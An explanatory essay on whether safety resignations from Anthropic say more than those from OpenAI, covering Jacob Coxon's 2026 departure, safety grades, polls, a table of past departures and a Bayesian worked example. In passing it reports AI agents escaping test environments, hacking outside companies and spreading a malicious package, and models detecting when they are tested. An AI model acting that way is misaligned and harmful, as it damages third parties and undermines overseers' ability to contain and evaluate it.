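# Does a safety resignation mean more when it comes from a safety-branded AI lab?

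## What is a safety resignation, and what had each company led people to expect?

In a safety resignation, someone voluntarily leaves an AI company and publicly links the decision to concern about the dangers of AI or the company's handling of them. A recent example is the departure of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading American developers. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

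The definition leaves out several kinds of departure. In a quiet exit, the leaver gives no public reason. They may be worried about safety, but outsiders cannot tell whether they left for that reason or because of exhaustion or a family move. A dismissal is the company's decision rather than the researcher's, even when the researcher had raised alarms. A move for pay is voluntary and often public, but the leaver does not connect it to danger. Real departures mix these motives, and a person with both a better offer and a real worry about safety may mention only the worry. The definition uses the stated reason because outsiders can observe it. It also does not require a job in safety. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from very large amounts of text.

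A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so developers learn what it can do largely by testing it afterwards. Safety researchers do much of this testing. They check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, try to make it act as its developers intend (alignment), and study its internal workings. Companies pay for this work partly because a misbehaving model drives away customers and attracts regulators. Some of their senior staff also believe that later systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Employees see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders may never see, so their actions and their statements about their employer can provide information that is hard to get any other way.

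### Two companies with a safety mission

A group of OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left after disagreements with the company's leadership and founded Anthropic in 2021 as what they called an AI safety and research company. Several of them had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed how much language models improve with more data and computing power. That work helped start the competition that the founders now hoped to make safer.

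The central argument for safety-branded labs is that careful developers should be at the frontier. If other developers will build powerful AI anyway, a cautious group that stays away does not prevent the danger and only leaves the work to people who worry less. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic also argued that safety research needs access to frontier models, because some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability and some methods for correcting them work only on large models. A company at the frontier can also show competitors that safeguards are affordable, and lawmakers are more likely to listen to it.

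Staying there is expensive, so the company has to attract investors and sell products, and each strong product gives rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in the same 2023 statement. As evidence of restraint, it pointed out that it had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus, it was advertising its models as better than its competitors'.

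Whether the argument holds depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If the other companies would have moved about as fast, its presence does little harm and any influence it has is a gain. If its models and its investors' money speed everyone up, it adds to the danger it set out to reduce. Critics who take the second view often cite the founders' work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. They say that before ChatGPT, neither Google nor the Chinese companies were willing to spend on language models at OpenAI's scale, so that work may have created a race that, according to the argument, was inevitable. Coxon's complaint was about the same premise. As The Next Web summarised it, researchers at both companies see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

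OpenAI had made a similar promise earlier. Its founders created it in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of the need to earn a return. In its 2018 charter, it also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. It became more commercial in stages, adding a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019, taking large investments from Microsoft, and then succeeding with ChatGPT from late 2022. In 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and left the non-profit in control. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation.

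A safety-branded lab is a developer that presents caution about AI's dangers as a main reason it exists. Both companies qualify, going by their founding documents. By 2026 the label suits Anthropic better, but the difference is one of degree and has changed over time.

### How large was the difference in expectations?

How surprising a resignation is depends on what an observer already believed about the company's conduct. Specialists and the general public seem to have had rather different expectations of these two companies.

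The most direct comparison for specialists is the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ and OpenAI second with a C.

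| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- |
| Overall (score) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) |

The overall letter grades are a poor guide to the size of the gap. Both companies had a C+ in the previous edition, from winter 2025. OpenAI has since lost that grade, but it missed the 2.3 cutoff on the institute's scale by only 0.02 points, so the change in letter is weak evidence that it fell behind during 2026. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The two scores differ by 0.38, roughly one step on the scale, such as from C+ to B-. Anthropic's lead is real but not large, and it rests on the judgement of seven people.

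Anthropic scored a full letter grade above OpenAI in governance and accountability, the widest gap in any area. The reviewers looked there at company structure, protection for whistleblowers and each company's record of handling internal criticism, so an observer who relied on these grades would have expected Anthropic to deal better with a worried employee. Coxon's complaint was closest to another area, existential safety, which covers plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than today's. Both companies got a D+ in that area, so the grades were no reason to expect much more of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

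Surveys of the general public give a less consistent picture. In May 2026, Axios and the pollster Harris published their annual ranking of the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in the United States (Axios, 2026). Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans and Democrats scored Anthropic within one point of each other, but their scores for OpenAI differed by 12 points. The ranking covers reputation in general, so a high place does not show that people thought Anthropic was careful with dangerous technology. But Anthropic's reputation probably benefited from an earlier, widely reported dispute in which it refused to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

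Three months later, a different survey ranked the two companies' chief executives in the opposite order. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, 31% trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and 24% trusted Amodei. Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35%, and Altman came second.

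The reversal could have arisen because the survey was about individuals, covered only young adults, or came out after both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The form of the question may matter more. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, put the share who distrusted Altman at 69%. Since the other 31% trusted him, nobody was undecided. If respondents could not answer "don't know", many who had never heard of Amodei would have been counted as not trusting him.

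Many people had not heard of his company. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered voters in which 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. Only 1.8% said they had heard of a fictional company on the list, so few respondents were ticking names at random. Awareness of Anthropic was 26 percentage points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less.

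People can have heard of a company without having a view of its safety record. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe. About 14% chose Anthropic, 30% chose the government and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In the same survey, only 9% thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves.

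The public and a departing researcher may also mean different things by danger. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fear in every state was that AI would take people's jobs, which 64% of respondents shared. The public could think a company is doing badly on jobs even if it is the most careful company about keeping control of its models, or the reverse.

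These figures suggest that Anthropic's reputation for safety is strongest among people who follow the industry, including journalists, policy staff and other researchers. Even for them, the published grades support only a modest difference between what to expect of Anthropic and of other companies. Much of the public had hardly any expectations of Anthropic that a resignation could upset.

### How 2026 changed those expectations

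Several events in 2026 gave observers reason to revise their view of one or both companies. The first was a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had tied the safeguards a model needs to the dangers it poses. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment, and the experts who graded the company for the Future of Life Institute recommended that it reverse the change.

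Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have each since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but, according to the Future of Life Institute, only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. The February change therefore removed one of the clearer differences between Anthropic and its rivals, without putting Anthropic behind them. People who had trusted Anthropic because of its commitment to pause had to revise their expectations the most.

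Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, which is strong evidence that it will give up revenue for a principle. But the reviewers also criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an air strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system in that case, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

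In the summer, models from OpenAI coordinated to escape a secure testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, without OpenAI noticing at the time. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps) from both OpenAI and Anthropic reaching the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacking into other companies. The OpenAI attack drew more attention, but both companies had failed to contain their own models during a test. Anyone who had assumed that a safety-branded lab would at least manage this had to reconsider.

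In August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its new Astra model because of the model's "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to TechSpot. People would have expected this kind of caution from Anthropic.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Outside shareholders normally push a company towards profit, so the filing looks like a step away from the founding purpose of a company that presents itself as cautious. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to limit that pressure. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and it can elect a majority of the board. Nobody yet knows how well this will work under financial strain.

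On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No other company had agreed to do the same, so the decision restored a little of what the February change had removed.

The significance of a particular resignation depends partly on what people expected of the company at the time. When Coxon left in September, observers already knew about the weakened pause commitment and the summer break-ins, but not about the share sale or the delayed training run. The company still had the highest published safety grades, but it had recently given people several reasons to doubt it.

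### Two opposing answers

Most people probably think at first that a safety resignation from Anthropic should worry them more than one from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* called Coxon's departure "all the more striking" because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity. On this view, people already assume a commercial company will cut corners, so they learn little when an employee leaves and says so. They have more to revise if the employee says it of the company they trusted most. They may also conclude that if the most careful developer is not careful enough, the others are unlikely to be.

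The opposing answer is that outsiders may learn mostly what the leaver thinks of building frontier AI at all from a safety resignation at Anthropic, and little about what had been happening inside the company. A company that advertises its concern about AI tends to attract people who were already worried, and they may resign over faults that staff elsewhere would put up with. This is a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from who joined rather than how the company treated them. Also, a researcher who is unhappy with safety at OpenAI can apply to Anthropic, but one who is unhappy with safety at Anthropic has few places to go that look more careful, and may conclude, as Coxon did, that the only option left is to quit the industry.

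## What did the people who left OpenAI and Anthropic say?

A complaint about building frontier AI at all applies to Anthropic's competitors too, so it gives outsiders less reason to lower their opinion of Anthropic in particular than a complaint about how Anthropic behaves. Whether a resignation means more when it comes from a safety-branded lab therefore depends partly on what the people who left complained about.

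Some people who left object to the company's conduct, saying, for example, that it releases products before testing them properly. Others object to the race between companies, which they think pushes even a well-meaning developer to move too fast. A third group objects to the technology itself, because they think nobody yet knows how to build it safely. These complaints differ in who would have to change to resolve them. The company can fix its own conduct, but it cannot end a race unless its competitors also slow down. If the technology is the problem, even an agreement between companies to slow down helps only if they use the time to learn how to build it safely.

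Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make today's AI possible, is a clear example of the third group. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). He said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly.

The table covers the best-known departures from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

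| Person | Employer, role and time there | Left | Main complaint | Target | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher, about 2 years | April 2024 | OpenAI would not behave responsibly when it neared AGI | Conduct | Founded a forecasting non-profit |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, co-founder and chief scientist, over 8 years | May 2024 | None stated | None | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
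| Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-head of a safety team, over 3 years | May 2024 | Products came before safety | Conduct | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, policy researcher and adviser, 6 years | October 2024 | No company or government is ready for AGI | The whole industry and governments | Independent policy work |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher, 4 years | November 2024 | The race to AGI is a dangerous gamble | Race | Independent writing |
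| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, economist, 2 years | February 2026 | Advertising would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate users | Conduct | Wrote about it in the New York Times |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of a safeguards research team, over 2 years | February 2026 | People and organisations struggle to act on their values | Unclear | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining researcher, 4 months (previously at OpenAI) | September 2026 | Companies are racing to build something they cannot control | Race | Interviews about slowing AI |

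### The departures from OpenAI

Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024.

Leike explained his decision to leave in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. In his view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models.

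This is strong evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because Leike ran the work that he said the company was neglecting, and outsiders could check part of his complaint. People familiar with the team told reporters that month that it had never received the promised computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not dispute the criticism and said Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar research, so he evidently thought a different company could do better.

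Sutskever's reasons for leaving are less clear. In November 2023 he and other board members removed Altman, who returned within days, and Sutskever publicly said he regretted his part. Fortune reports that he resigned amid disputes over how much priority to give safety. But in his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he helped found Safe Superintelligence, which promised to work only on safe superintelligence and to protect that work from short-term commercial pressure. The choice suggests that he was unhappy with OpenAI's commercial direction, but he did not say so. His departure was therefore a quiet exit rather than a safety resignation, though the press often groups him with Leike.

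Kokotajlo had left a month before them. He wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He also refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, at the risk of losing his shares. In June he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. His complaint was mainly about conduct, because he blamed OpenAI for how it was competing and did not present it as a reluctant participant in the race. Much of the complaint was also a prediction, which outsiders could not check as they could Leike's account of computing power. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about the risks.

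Brundage had advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready, and neither was the world. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly to publish more freely and to give policy advice that people would see as independent. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it disbanded his team. Brundage later started a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. He linked his departure to the dangers of AI much more loosely than Leike did, so it would be a misreading to count the two departures as equally serious accusations against OpenAI.

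Adler's complaint is the most useful to compare with Coxon's. He had worked at OpenAI on product safety and on testing models for dangerous capabilities. He left in November 2024 but didn't announce it until January 2025. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and that no lab had a solution to alignment. He also argued that even a lab that truly wanted to be responsible could not escape the problem, because others could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to speed up. Coxon made nearly the same argument 20 months later when he left Anthropic, so this objection to the race does not come only from people leaving safety-branded labs.

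Hitzig resigned in February 2026, as OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. She wrote in a New York Times essay that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. She argued that a business that earned money from those conversations would have an incentive to manipulate its users. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she suggested other ways to pay for free access or to oversee how the company used personal data. OpenAI said it would label the ads clearly, keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, and not sell conversations to advertisers.

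The danger she described is very different from losing control of a superhuman system, so some readers may not count hers as a safety resignation. But her complaint about a company's own decision is one of the clearest among these cases. Anthropic had announced the same month that Claude would not carry advertising, so competition had not forced every developer to make the same choice.

### How a dismissal differs from a resignation

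In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document with ideas about safety that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

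Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing what he shared and what the rules allowed.

Leike knew OpenAI well and resigned because he had decided he could no longer work there, while Aschenbrenner was fired and might otherwise have stayed for years. Aschenbrenner's dismissal is better evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who discuss safety work with outsiders, though what it shows depends on whose account is right. Counting him among OpenAI's safety resignations would make the company look worse for a reason largely unrelated to what the count is meant to measure.

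### The quieter departures from Anthropic, and Sharma

Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from people who quit, and that most of this criticism had targeted OpenAI. Anthropic has still lost well-known staff, but most of the following people simply announced a new job or project.

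John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, and stressed that OpenAI's leaders supported alignment research. He left Anthropic about six months later and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He did not publicly accuse Anthropic of neglecting safety. Joel Pobar, an engineer who worked on running Anthropic's models efficiently, went to Meta in 2025. Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, who led work on Anthropic's coding product, left for the software company Cursor that July and returned within about two weeks. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left in early 2026 to start something of their own.

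More surprisingly, Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, left that February to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, in charge of anticipating severe harms from its models. When he announced the move, he warned that AI could cause extreme and even irreversible harm. So a safety researcher who is worried about AI can leave Anthropic for OpenAI without complaining about Anthropic.

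News outlets are more likely to report on senior people and on moves between famous companies, so these names are not a representative sample of the people who left Anthropic. It is also hard to infer what people thought from their silence, because both companies have at some point used non-disparagement agreements.

Sharma was the first person to make a widely noticed public statement of alarm on leaving Anthropic. He led its Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against the use of AI to make biological weapons, and on why chatbots flatter their users. His resignation letter of February 2026 warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI was one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what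 mattered most. The remark about pressure may be a criticism of the company's conduct, but he gave no example of a decision he thought was wrong, so readers cannot tell how serious the problem was or whether the race had caused it. He planned to return to Britain, study poetry and stay out of public view for a while. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

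### What Coxon said

Coxon was 27 when he announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining and was not on a safety team, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher. Pretraining makes models more capable, so he was quitting the kind of work he wanted the companies to slow down.

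In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares had vested. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) noted accounts of an even shorter stay, with one dating his arrival to July and some critics saying he had been there for six weeks. On any of these accounts, he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

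In his posts, he said he expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and helps design even more capable successors.

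Nolan quoted him as saying that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no competitor would act as responsibly. He did not think a private company should begin the final stage of this work, and he wrote that stopping the race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers still at the companies to reconsider what they were doing and to use the moment "to call for different conditions", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

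None of this exposed a hidden incident. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believed. Axios called him a whistleblower, a word that usually describes someone who reveals wrongdoing, but he had not reported any at Anthropic. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed parts of his account, mainly about what people there believed about the danger.

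In the interviews that followed, he was more favourable to Anthropic than his first post had suggested. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He told Axios much the same, and said he was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models. He also thought people sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing ahead.

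Part of his worry was about the technology and would remain even if the companies stopped racing. He said models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. A developer learns less from a safety test if the model might behave differently when it does not detect one. More time would help only if researchers used it to find better methods. But he did not regard today's systems as a threat to civilisation, and remained enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. He wanted developers to slow down, but did not argue that they should never build more powerful systems.

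### Can a company be the most responsible and still irresponsible?

Anthropic can be "far and away the most responsible player" even if "neither company is acting responsibly." The first statement is about how Anthropic compares with OpenAI, and the second is about whether it does what Coxon thinks the danger demands. In Coxon's view, taking part in the race is unsafe even with Anthropic's care in testing and releasing its models.

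He compared the two companies after more than two years at OpenAI and only a few months at Anthropic. He had a fairly good basis for describing the attitudes of OpenAI's staff, at least in the teams he knew. But he joined Anthropic after it had weakened, in February, its commitment to pause, so he could not compare its conduct before and after that change from the inside. A pretraining researcher also may not see how a company decides that a model is safe enough to release. His statement that he saw no corners cut is mild evidence in Anthropic's favour, but someone who had run its safety tests for several years would be a better witness.

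Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff were more worried than Coxon implied. The day before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Coxon may still have been right about the typical OpenAI employee, since people who sign open letters are likely to be unusually concerned. But the difference between the two workforces may be smaller than he implied.

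Anthropic's disclosures complicate Coxon's judgement of its conduct. On 9 September, the day after he resigned, the company published a deeper review of its models' break-ins, which had happened during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. Gonzales recounts that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and that 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic did not discover another incident, which happened in January, until August. It also withdrew part of its earlier explanation, admitting it had been too confident that the models believed they were in a simulation. None of this contradicts what Coxon said, because it does not show that anyone knowingly skipped a safety step, but it does show that a company can make serious mistakes even when an employee sees nobody cutting corners.

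### How the companies answered Coxon

Neither company commented at first, according to Huamani (2026) in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI later declined requests for comment from three news outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that it had always been open about both the benefits and the "unprecedented risks" of AI. It cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said set out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

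Coxon had accused Anthropic of racing, and the policy was less reassuring about racing after the February change. The reply would have been reasonable if the accusation had been careless testing.

Dario Amodei responded more directly, publishing an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for companies to slow the development of frontier AI. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo argued that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger but kept building. Amodei wrote in the essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models.

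Coxon was more generous. He told ABC News that the essay was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted. His proposals also overlapped with Amodei's. Coxon suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing on limits to AI that improves itself, with international agreements to follow. Anthropic had argued for legally enforceable ways for competing companies to coordinate, according to Gonzales. The two men disagreed mainly about what Anthropic should do until such an agreement exists. Amodei wanted it to stay at the frontier and go more slowly, while Coxon had decided that he, at least, should stop helping.

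### Are Anthropic departures more often about the race?

The departures in the table don't divide clearly into people who left OpenAI because of what it does and people who left Anthropic because of the race, as Coxon's case might suggest. The table has five people from OpenAI, not counting Sutskever, who made no complaint, and two from Anthropic. Of the five from OpenAI, three objected mainly to the company's conduct, one to the race, and one to how unprepared the whole industry and governments were. Of the two from Anthropic, one objected to the race, and the other's objection is unclear.

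Chance could easily produce this pattern. Two of the seven complaints are about the race. If any two of the seven people were equally likely to have made them, at least one would come from someone who left Anthropic 52% of the time (11 of the 21 possible pairs). All three clear complaints about conduct came from people who left OpenAI, which is slightly more suggestive, but that would happen by chance 29% of the time. It also depends on leaving Sharma out of that group. If his sentence about pressure counts as a complaint about conduct, the proportions are nearly the same, at three in five for OpenAI and one in two for Anthropic.

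The choice of cases also matters. William Saunders, another member of the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in early 2024 and later compared the company's approach to the building of the Titanic. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI, and *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, likened their exit to Coxon's. Adding them and Saunders would strengthen the pattern. But these are again the cases people remember, and someone who left OpenAI with a mild complaint about the race would be easier to forget.

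The departures are also hard to compare because they happened at different times. Kokotajlo and Leike left in 2024. Coxon left in September 2026, when models were far more capable and hundreds of employees at several companies had already called for a way to slow down. Someone leaving OpenAI that month might well have complained about the race too. Coxon complained about both companies and had learned about the industry mostly at OpenAI, so counting him only as an Anthropic case is somewhat arbitrary.

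There is still good reason to expect a difference. If Anthropic is more careful, its employees should have fewer lapses to complain about, and those who leave over safety will more often object to the race or to the technology. An employee who stops believing Anthropic's argument for taking part in the race also has a reason to leave, even if the company is keeping its promises. Seven complaints are too few to confirm this pattern. It would be evidence against the pattern if a former Anthropic employee described a specific failure, as Leike did when he said his team could not get enough computing power, but neither Sharma nor Coxon did so.

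## How much should one departure change an observer's mind?

Outsiders had no specific failure to judge, so they had to decide how much the departures of Sharma and Coxon from Anthropic meant in themselves. Bayes' rule is the standard method for this. Observers start with what they already believed about the company, then adjust that belief according to how much more likely the news would be if the company were behaving badly than if it were not.

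The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is even odds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) gives the rule in one line:

*odds after the news = likelihood ratio × odds before the news*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 should not change an observer's belief, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the stronger the evidence for the hypothesis.

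Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test in a population where 3% of people use heroin. The test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users, so a positive result is 9.5 times as likely for a user as for a non-user. A positive result raises the probability that a randomly chosen person uses heroin from 3% to about 23%, so the person still probably does not use it. People who ignore the initial 3% commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In the same way, a resignation can be a good reason to think worse of a company without being enough to conclude that it behaves badly.

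### An invented example with two companies

Suppose an observer is considering whether a company takes risks its own safety staff would find unacceptable, and learns that someone has publicly resigned from it over safety in the past year. The observer trusts Company A more than Company B. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Company A | Company B | Company A, if its staff leave readily |
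|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the hypothesis before the news | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a public safety exit in a year if the hypothesis is true | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of one if the hypothesis is false | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Belief after the news | 60% | 75% | 33% |

For Company A, odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 6 to 4 (60%). For Company B, even odds (50%) become 3 to 1 (75%). The departure from A raises the observer's estimate by 40 percentage points and the departure from B raises it by 25, but B is still more worrying. A journalist deciding which resignation is bigger news might care most about the change, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect first should care more about the final probability.

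In the last column, the observer's trust in A is the same as before, but A's staff are quick to leave even when the company behaves well, perhaps because it hires people who were already worried about AI. An exit from A moves the observer by only 13 points, about half as far as an exit from B. How informative a departure is depends on how likely it would be at a well-behaved company and at a badly behaved one, so a good reputation does not by itself make a departure more informative.

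An observer who trusts a company more will sometimes change their mind less. With a likelihood ratio of 6, someone who starts at 20% moves up 40 points, but someone who starts at 2% moves up only 9, to 11%, because their trust in the company makes it easier to believe the leaver was mistaken. The largest movement for this ratio comes from a starting belief of about 29%. The gap between 20% and 50% is also probably wider than the published safety grades for Anthropic and OpenAI would justify.

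The likelihood ratio is usually a better measure of the evidence itself than the change in percentage points, which depends heavily on the starting belief. Some philosophers disagree and prefer to measure support by how far a belief moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the opposing view of biostatistician Richard Royall, who argued that scientists should rely on likelihoods because they are more objective than starting beliefs. For example, an admirer and a critic of Anthropic could agree that a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 3 and still disagree about whether the company is reckless.

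### Why surprise is not enough

A resignation can be surprising without being evidence of bad conduct. People often find a resignation from a safety-branded lab more alarming because they did not expect it. In the example, the observer put the chance of an exit in a given year at 10% for Company A and 40% for Company B, so an exit from A is four times as surprising. But if the chance at A were 5% whether or not the company behaved badly, an exit would be even more surprising and would give the observer no evidence about its conduct.

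A surprising event is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it would be much less surprising were the hypothesis true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two symptoms of a heart attack. Even if every heart attack caused both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, chest pain would be the better sign because it is much less common in general. Similarly, how much a resignation with a public warning should change an observer's mind depends on how often people leave well-run AI companies that way.

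Warnings from departing employees could be common even at a company where nothing is wrong. Some employees who were leaving anyway, for health, pay or another project, may also mention a real worry about AI, so higher turnover produces more warnings. Others may object to building frontier AI anywhere. These departures weaken the evidence unless they are also more common at badly behaved companies.

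Nobody has measured these chances for Anthropic or OpenAI. But observers need only the ratio between them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that even a rough range for that ratio is useful. Someone who starts at 20% and thinks the ratio is between 2 and 6 should end between 33% and 60%. That range is wide, but it rules out both ignoring the departure and treating it as proof.

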